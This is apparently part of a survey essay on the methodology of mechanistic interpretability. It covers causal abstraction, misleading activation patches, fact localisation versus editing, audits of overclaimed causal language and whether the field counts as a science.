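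Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. The combined account gave a minimum of at least 95 per cent for 45 networks but close to zero for about half, so its average was 50.4 per cent. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work as the account describes. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of places.

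This is strong evidence that the combined account describes the networks for which it gave high guarantees. It is weaker evidence against the coset account, because the researchers had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof and, as they admit, may have been too pessimistic. The proofs also don't show that an explanation is the only correct one, since another could yield an equally good guarantee. All the networks the researchers examined had the properties the two earlier teams reported, so those properties weren't enough to show which algorithm a network used.

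### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

Interchange interventions compare a network with an algorithm through a translation, and the result depends on which translations researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if they allow any reversible translation of each layer's activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

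- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, for any output there are some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means the activations at any layer identify the input. A sufficiently flexible translation can therefore recover the input and compute from it the value of any variable in the algorithm. Under the third assumption, it can also turn the result of an intervention back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The translation, rather than the network, then produces the match. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers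 with random weights, if we ignore rounding, but accept that the third can fail.

They then tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. In one experiment, the task was to complete "John gave a drink to", and a simple algorithm checked the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions, although they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The translation also worked, less accurately, for two small trained models that had never learned the task.

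In the largest model, with 410 million weights, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible translation gave near-perfect results before, during and after that point. Results for linear translations, here rotations, improved roughly in step with the model.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that researchers will find it or that it will work on new data. On a simpler task, one of the three algorithms never did better than about 50 per cent, perhaps because the translation wasn't flexible enough. The translation for the drinks task failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Researchers can therefore catch some false matches by testing on data that differ from the training data in a relevant way, though new sentences with the same names would not have exposed this one.

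Researchers can also restrict the translations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear ones if there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant information linearly. But how a model stores information is part of what researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. That makes linear translations a sensible default for language models, but it doesn't show that they are always right.

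Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear translations can create false matches. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Suppose the neuron reads −3 for "the man next to the counter" and +3 for "the woman next to the counter". Another direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and it reads −1 for both sentences, so the model writes "is". A translation can combine the two into a single direction at 45 degrees to each. Patching that direction from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 3, half the difference between the gender readings, to both the gender and verb readings. The verb reading rises to 2, and the model writes "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender for this.

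In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour would reveal the error, because it writes "is" for both sentences. But the researchers also found such false matches in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the translation is therefore necessary, but not enough to rule out false matches.

### The dead salmon

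In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity predicted what the photographs showed. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm at each, about 500 will seem active by chance.

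Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations across each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon is inexact because the fish had no information about the photographs, while a random network preserves information about the words in its input, as the work on features in random transformers also suggests. The probe may therefore have found real information about sentiment, but this would not show that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training.

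To guard against this error, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random copy does as well as the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

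In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on 20 random copies. The advantage grew in later layers, though, and with so few copies the test could easily miss a real difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. In a Pythia model, the final layers passed a test of whether they represent where places are.

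Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". It shows that training made a difference, but two incompatible explanations could both pass the test. They therefore want researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report that uncertainty instead of choosing one.

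### Is it a problem to have several explanations?

Scientists often accept more than one description of the same thing. Physicists can describe a moving object with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same results. The representation and coset accounts are also largely compatible, since the same neurons have both properties. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues would expect this, because they think the best description depends on its purpose.

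But this doesn't answer the objection from the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. If a neuron detects "neither" in one explanation and "not both" in another, the two explanations describe it at the same level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe that each network has one ideal explanation, would need further evidence to choose between them.

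Some researchers don't think they need to choose between incompatible explanations. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found this way still help people predict and control the model. In *The Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues take a similar practical view and accept that no network has a single correct explanation. But they hold that which explanation does best is an objective matter once researchers have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation and the measure of error.

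This position seems the most defensible, but it requires saying precisely what the explanation is for. Suppose a model has two circuits that can each produce instructions for making a weapon. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can use either circuit. Someone who wants to remove the ability has to find both, and a test that either circuit can pass on its own won't show that the other exists.

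## Do published claims go beyond their evidence?

Even when researchers have settled what an explanation is for, their experiments may support less than they claim. One way to check is to compare a claim with the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Association is about whether two things go together, intervention is about what happens if somebody changes one of them, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. They stress that evidence at one level doesn't by itself answer a question at a higher one.

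### Three questions about refusal

Suppose a probe reads a model's activations *h* at one layer and predicts *y*, whether the model will refuse. If it succeeds, then

*P*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *P*(*y*)

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer helps to produce it. An earlier layer might detect that a request mentions a weapon and pass this information both to the probed layer and, by another route, to the parts of the model that cause the refusal. The probe would then work even if the model never used the activations the probe reads, and control tasks wouldn't reveal this.

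In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal. Steering along such a direction is an intervention, so the comparison is now between

*P*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) and *P*(*y*)

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to *h*′ instead of waiting for an input that produces them. If the two differ, changing the activations at that point changes how often the model refuses the kinds of prompt tested. That doesn't make the direction *the* refusal mechanism. Other directions may work as well, and this one may mix refusal with some other concept. Nor does it show that steering will stop a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

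The third question is whether a model that answered a particular jailbreak prompt would have refused it with different activations. We can't answer this from an average refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, and 70 after we add the refusal direction. The model may now refuse 50 of the 80 prompts it used to answer, or it may refuse 60 of them and answer 10 that it used to refuse.

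We can rerun a network on the same case with a change, which we can't do with a patient, but the result holds only for that run. It is harder to tell whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because we must first decide which activations would have differed and which would have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues say that answering such questions requires a structural model, and they leave open when activation patching gives the right answer.

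### An audit of wording, done by language models

Joshi and colleagues then ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. They gave each claim one level for what the method could establish and another for what the wording asserted. For example, a claim that a model "encodes" grammar (level 3), based on a probe (level 1), had a gap of two levels.

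Of the 185 claims that could be rated, 99 went further than their evidence, 76 by one level and 23 by two. That is 53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 63. The other 86 matched their evidence or were worded more weakly. One more claim had no method to rate. The rate of overstatement was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. It was highest for papers on circuits, at an average of 64 per cent, and lowest for applied work, at 35 per cent.

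Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, was the main annotator. It read the papers, picked out the claims and rated them. People defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples the model used. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 84 per cent needed no correction.

To measure agreement, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rate the same claims with the same instructions. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34 per cent of the claims. DeepSeek V3 found a gap between the two levels in 34 per cent of claims and Mistral Large in 66 per cent. Opus 4.5 found one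 in 42 per cent when it worked from a fixed prompt.

Even good agreement between the models would have limited value. They were trained on overlapping text, including papers in this field, so they may make the same mistakes. They also all rated claims picked by Opus 4.5, so the test doesn't show whether it picked the right ones.

Joshi and colleagues warn that the wording may be a convention. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean "can be decoded from", and "the circuit" may mean only the circuit they found. Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from such habits lowered the gap rate to 47.0 per cent. Joshi and colleagues counted "may encode" as "encodes" to measure how a hurried reader might take a claim. One paper's claim to have fully reverse engineered an algorithm counted as overstated, although several groups had replicated the paper's findings. Joshi and colleagues say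 nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

Another problem with the coding is that its top level, for counterfactual claims, includes "the circuit" alongside "encodes" and "computes". A claim that only one circuit exists isn't counterfactual, and in another appendix Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a question of identifiability, not of levels. Their checklist for authors also lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so a probing paper could follow the checklist and still be coded as claiming two levels more than its evidence supports. The study is therefore decent evidence that much of the field's wording is open to a stronger reading than the evidence supports, but the exact percentage means little.

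### Looking for stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions that connect their results to their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't open a pathway that is normally inactive. Work with sparse autoencoders often assumes that the dictionary contains the model's own features and not one of many equally good alternative sets. Lin and Liu complain that researchers report a score, such as faithfulness, where they should state an assumption. The score measures what changed after an intervention, but researchers still need the assumption to justify attributing that change to one mechanism.

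They first audited ten papers, which they selected on purpose to cover several methods. One person did the coding:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section that sets out the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A score used in place of an assumption | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

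Some of these decisions are debatable. Lin and Liu gave the paper on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small a "no" on whether it tested its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues' completeness test checked the assumption that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, and revealed large failures. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not engaging with an objection that other researchers published only the following year.

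The second audit covered 30 papers. Its two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, method, venue and year. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but abstracts rarely mention such sections, so the full papers may have them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

Agreement was poor on whether a paper stated its assumptions. The coders gave the same answer for 57 per cent of papers, and from the published figures we can work out that chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is then

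(0.57 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may be unclear instead. They don't offer the audits as estimates of how common the problem is.

None of these three audits can show that a causal claim is wrong. For that, somebody has to test the inference itself.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

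Researchers often try to confirm that they have found where a model stores a piece of information by editing it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, can reproduce.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the prompt was "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. If it rose to 0.5, the tracing effect would be

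(0.5 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54

They edited the facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers chose that layer from average tracing results. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. In GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

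ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the last layer's failures. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks. These tasks included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, the last of which closely resembles tracing. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 per cent of the variation.

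They concluded that tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change of weights can override it. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing may well be right about where a fact is, but a successful edit doesn't confirm it. The experiments used short English prompts and two models, neither of them large, so the results might not hold for other kinds of knowledge or bigger models.

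### A patch that opens a new path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a way for patching to mislead even when it changes the output exactly as predicted. It arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and

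output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second would have one, but it is always 0. The third carries the input.

We run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. If we patch the third neuron, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. Suppose we instead patch the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Between the two runs, the first neuron differs by 4 and the second by 0, so the patch adds half the total difference, 2, to each. The three neurons then hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the patch has used a difference in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally zero. The false match that Sutter and colleagues built from a gender neuron and a verb direction works the same way.

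Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to". They used distributed alignment search to learn directions for the order in which the two names first appear. One direction was in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the other was in the residual stream. A successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name, which reduces the logit difference by more than 100 per cent:

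| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Patches that changed the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

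The direction in the residual stream worked about equally well in each of the researchers' tests. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when they removed the part that has no effect on later layers, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. An MLP layer can contain many such directions. This one turns 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a more effective direction after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

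They think this also explains Hase and colleagues' result. In a larger version of GPT-2, a ROME edit at many layers was nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, and the intervention stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the model's output. A ROME edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations normally vary in some ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction can include a part with no effect. Removing that part may weaken the patch even when the direction is good.

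They showed this with the copying network. Its output changes only when the neurons change along (0, 2, 1), so the part of any direction that matters is the part along that line. They patched that part of the third neuron's direction and got 1.8 instead of 5, which means that the good direction fails the test. But they left the part at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Doing the sums both ways gives these outputs:

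| Direction | Whole direction | Relevant part, unscaled | Relevant part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mix of the first two | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the good direction does worse than the misleading one, and with rescaling both pass. Either way, the test can't be used to distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, because only one line matters to the output. This weakens the toy example but not the result for GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs and a direction can fail the test. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the natural one.

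Wu and colleagues also objected that a patch shows nothing if it changes the answer only 4 per cent of the time. They distrust the logit difference because it can halve when a probability barely changes, for example from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning in general, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5. Reducing that by 46.7 per cent cuts the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a single one with that much influence would matter.

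The objection to Makelov and colleagues' work on facts is stronger. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say this shows only that some direction can make the model return a given answer, which isn't surprising. The work on names doesn't have this problem, because the test sentences used new names and templates.

The two groups hardly differ on what GPT-2 does. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patches changed the answer as predicted about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer, and they concluded that the layer carries almost no information about the order of the names. The groups disagree about whether the MLP direction ever looked like a success. Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory presupposes a true one, which is hard to define. For example,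 the layer could contain two real signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because the same argument would apply to every MLP layer between two communicating parts.

### What authors could state

Joshi and colleagues want authors to name the exact quantity they estimated, the interventions they used and the explanations they haven't ruled out. Lin and Liu ask for a numbered list of assumptions, with evidence for each and an account of what changes if it fails. For a steering study of refusal, the result might look like this (the details are invented):

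| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The change in the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses when we subtract the direction |
| Assumption | Subtracting the direction doesn't damage the model in general |
| Test | Subtract random directions of the same length, and check answers to harmless requests |
| If the assumption fails | The direction affects refusal, but perhaps only because the model works badly without it |
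| Range | One model, requests in English, no jailbreaks |

This would have helped with the dispute over facts. Nobody who had written down both "how much of the true answer's probability comes back when we restore this layer" and "how much an edit to this layer raises a false answer's probability" would assume that one predicts the other. It would have helped less with patching. Authors could have listed the assumption that a patch opens no new pathway, but they would also have needed to know that an MLP layer makes this assumption so easy to violate.

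Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. They say this hasn't ended disputes there, but it has given critics something specific to challenge. Neither they nor Joshi and colleagues measured whether disclosing assumptions improves research on neural networks, or how much time it takes.

Stating the quantity and the range probably takes little extra work, since researchers must know both to run the experiment. Testing assumptions takes more, but Lin and Liu's detailed rules let authors instead say what finding would count against an assumption, which takes a sentence. A bigger danger, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors will paste the same standard list into every paper and reviewers will stop reading it.

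The rules fit exploratory work worst. Someone browsing the features of a new model doesn't yet know which assumptions matter, and having to defend them all could discourage or delay the work. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist shouldn't become a barrier to publication. But a lot of exploration includes quick interventions, so an exemption based on causal words alone would often not apply. A more sensible rule would let exploratory papers report an intervention's effect as a lead, with the untested assumptions listed beside it, and would require tests from papers that claim to have found the mechanism. If someone plans to rely on the refusal direction to keep a deployed model safe, a few extra experiments on new jailbreaks take little effort.

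## Is mechanistic interpretability a science yet?

Critics who say the field isn't yet a science can mean several different things:

- Researchers propose hypotheses that no result could refute.
- Their results don't replicate.
- Their explanations predict nothing about new cases.
- They share no theory.

These complaints need separate answers because the evidence for each is different. Lipton's 2016 remark about "quasi-scientific" claims concerned undefined terms, which is a slightly different complaint from any of these.

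### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers relied too much on intuition. They had in mind pictures of the parts of an input that seem "important" to a decision, and measurements of what single neurons respond to. Such results give people an impression of how a network works, but the impression can survive any experiment if nobody says what would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses, which they ranked from very weak to strong. This invented series, about a neuron that seems to respond to dogs, shows the idea:

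| Hypothesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The neuron has something to do with dogs | Hardly anything |
| It is more active on photographs of dogs than on other photographs | Equal activity on both |
| Removing it makes the network worse at recognising dogs | No change, or an improvement |
| Removing it costs at least 10 points of accuracy on dogs and under 1 point on cats, in drawings as well as photographs | A smaller loss on dogs, a larger one on cats, or a different result for drawings |

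The field has improved by this measure. Lee and colleagues think that causal and mechanistic work meets the standard better than older methods did, though they rate its hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Several prominent hypotheses have also failed, such as the idea that tracing a fact shows where to edit it. The audits of wording suggest that the problem now is often that published claims go beyond the hypotheses tested. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who require explanations to be falsifiable, say much less about how to apply that criterion than about their other three.

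### Three standards and a table

Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and tie each standard to a use. Someone who wants to repair a model by changing one component needs a diagnosis that could turn out to be wrong. Someone looking for bad reasoning behind acceptable answers needs a method that finds the same mechanism on every run and on unfamiliar inputs. And someone who wants to prevent failures needs to know what the model will do in conditions that nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods:

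| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on those predictions.

The paper rates no method as meeting all three standards, but it gives no rule for scoring and argues for only some of the ratings. It gives the most support for its ratings of sparse autoencoders. Steering along their features works on only some inputs, and one refusal feature failed on web text. The paper also cites Paulo and Belrose as showing that features depend on the training data, but that study kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed. Its result supports the "no" for reproducibility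 more directly.

The paper reports that experts improved a concept bottleneck model's predictions about knee X-rays by correcting its concepts, and that hand-picked concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. These findings are relevant to the first two ratings but don't explain the "no" for prediction. The paper hardly discusses probing. Two people who train the same probe on the same activations will probably get similar accuracy, but the paper's definition of reproducibility requires finding the same mechanism, and a probe alone doesn't identify one.

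The "no" for whether attention is falsifiable seems wrong. Jain and Wallace's experiments counted against the claim that attention explains a model's output, so the claim is falsifiable. Lee and colleagues make a similar mistake when they treat inconsistent steering as a failure of falsifiability. If a feature is supposed to control refusal and steering along it does nothing on half the prompts, the claim was falsifiable and failed the test. Their more serious complaint is that several features can affect the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick the true mechanism.

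Rating whole methods is also odd, since falsifiability is a property of claims. A researcher can use the same probe to claim that refusal is decodable from layer 12, which is easy to test, or that the model understands danger, which isn't. The table also has no row for circuits or activation patching, which supply much of the field's causal evidence.

### Proof, experiment and replication

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can observe every activation exactly, set it to any value, and repeat an experiment perfectly. Imprecise instruments or slightly different materials therefore can't make a replication fail, as they can in most sciences.

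Ayonrinde and Jaburi class interpretability as a natural science of formal, artificial objects. Natural sciences such as biology explain physical things by experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra prove things about abstract systems. A neural network is an abstract object made by people, a fixed function from inputs to outputs, but researchers study it by observing and experimenting. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics that describes what they observe, interpretability researchers have the mathematics from the start and need observations to understand it.

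Sometimes they can use proofs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible ten-token texts is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

Researchers can run a model on only a tiny sample of its possible inputs. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, but it needs an explanation precise enough to reason from, which researchers rarely have for large models. Most claims about language models therefore generalise from a sample, as in other natural sciences.

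Because an experiment on a model can be repeated exactly, running the same patch on the same sentences in the same model again only checks for mistakes in the code. An informative replication changes the sentences, the random seed, the model or the method of ablation, and many results then change. For instance, an autoencoder's features depend on the seed, and a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation. Replication also can't settle every dispute. Zhengxuan Wu's team repeated the patching experiment and got nearly the same numbers as Makelov and colleagues, but the two teams still disagreed about what the numbers meant.

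Researchers have made some successful predictions about new cases. For example, Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if they repeated Mary's name as well as John's. But a successful prediction supports an explanation much more strongly if the result would otherwise be unexpected, and someone could have guessed this one without knowing the circuit.

In a hypothetical example from Lee and colleagues, nobody has noticed that translation programs guess a person's gender from their profession. A researcher who found that a model's directions for gender and profession overlap could write test sentences about female doctors before seeing any mistakes. The researcher would have to choose a measure of overlap in advance, such as the angle between the two sets of directions, because different measures predict different failures.

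### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers can also check a method on something they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience this way on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Another team had mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it in full. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

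An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which are small internal stores. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to an explanation of that kind. Their analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically the chip has only one. They also removed each transistor, one at a time, and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting.

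That leaves 385 transistors that stopped one or two games. A transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as addition, so Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call any of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The methods found real structure in the chip, but not the sequence of steps that an engineer would describe.

The forum post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* treats this as a warning about activation patching, but removing a transistor is closer to ablation, and patching avoids part of the problem. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation. Patching between two sentences that differ only in their names partly isolates a function in this way.

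They recommended checking methods on systems whose workings are known. Interpretability researchers have done this with some success. For example, automatic methods have recovered the circuits of compiled transformers. But recovering the right connections doesn't explain what they compute, and compiled networks may be unusually tidy. It is hard to find a more realistic test, because researchers can't be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble ordinary ones.

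### Does the field have a paradigm?

Better tests wouldn't by themselves give researchers a shared theory. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described new fields as pre-paradigmatic, meaning their researchers haven't settled on common theories, methods and standards. Once they share a paradigm, they use it to solve puzzles. Problems it can't solve, called anomalies, may build up until they cause a crisis and eventually a new paradigm.

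Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, write that interpretability has no established paradigm, since researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, replies that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that used artificial networks to model the mind. Researchers in those fields already thought that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel identified stimuli that excite particular neurons. Neuroscientists also cool or burn parts of brains to see what stops working. Sparse autoencoders build on a method neuroscientists used in the 1990s.

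Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution simply by showing that networks contain interpretable structure. It ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and then sparse dictionaries, and it has anomalies of its own:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
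- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and there is no general way to tell where one ends.
- The theory doesn't explain why features lie at particular angles to one another.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the features in large ones turn out not to be basic units.
- It is unclear what it means for a feature to span several layers or attention heads.

His suggested way out is parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights *θ* instead of its activations:

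*θ* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

The aim is to find simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, then removing it shouldn't affect an answer about arithmetic. A feature would then be any property of the input that brings a component into use. Because the components must add up to the original weights, they can't leave out any part of the network.

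Sharkey says the existing methods are not yet robust or scalable enough to show that this works. Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that it sounded much like the second wave with weights in place of activations. Another reader asked what happens if the method leaves one large component that nobody can explain. The components would still add up correctly, but much of the network would remain unexplained.

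The argument about Kuhn's term is partly about words. Sharkey concedes that the question is subjective, that the field could count as pre-paradigmatic if we class it as machine learning, and that the answer may make little difference to what researchers should do. His evidence from methods is also weaker than it looks because, as one reader with a background in neuroscience pointed out, scientists in every field turn things up or down to see what happens. Both sides agree that researchers lack a good account of what a feature is, which is enough to support the complaint about theory.

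### Repeating old mistakes

Another reader objected that this history leaves out the wider research on explainable AI. The reader argued that Olah's term "mechanistic" distanced his work from methods with known weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods then failed in the same ways.

Some saliency maps failed a randomisation test in 2018, and the standard scores for feature labels did poorly on a similar test in 2025. In both cases, researchers had trusted results because they looked sensible. The comparison with the dead salmon applies the same lesson to probes.

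It is less true of studies that trace a circuit and then intervene on it, a step that saliency maps never required. Some of the strongest criticism has also come from mechanistic researchers. Nanda helped write both the paper on misleading patches and the one that found little benefit in probes built on autoencoder features. This self-correction is a good sign, but researchers could have borrowed the randomisation test years earlier.

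### The case for looking first

Olah and Jermyn think that if the field has no paradigm, researchers should rely more on qualitative observation. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and counting white blood cells came much later. A mature science can often reduce an experiment to one number because it has only a few hypotheses to compare, but a young science may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions.

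Olah and Jermyn also warn that a single number can hide most of what matters. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They complain that some papers measure a quantity carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. They made this mistake themselves with a new way of training feature dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and they discovered the problem only when they inspected the features.

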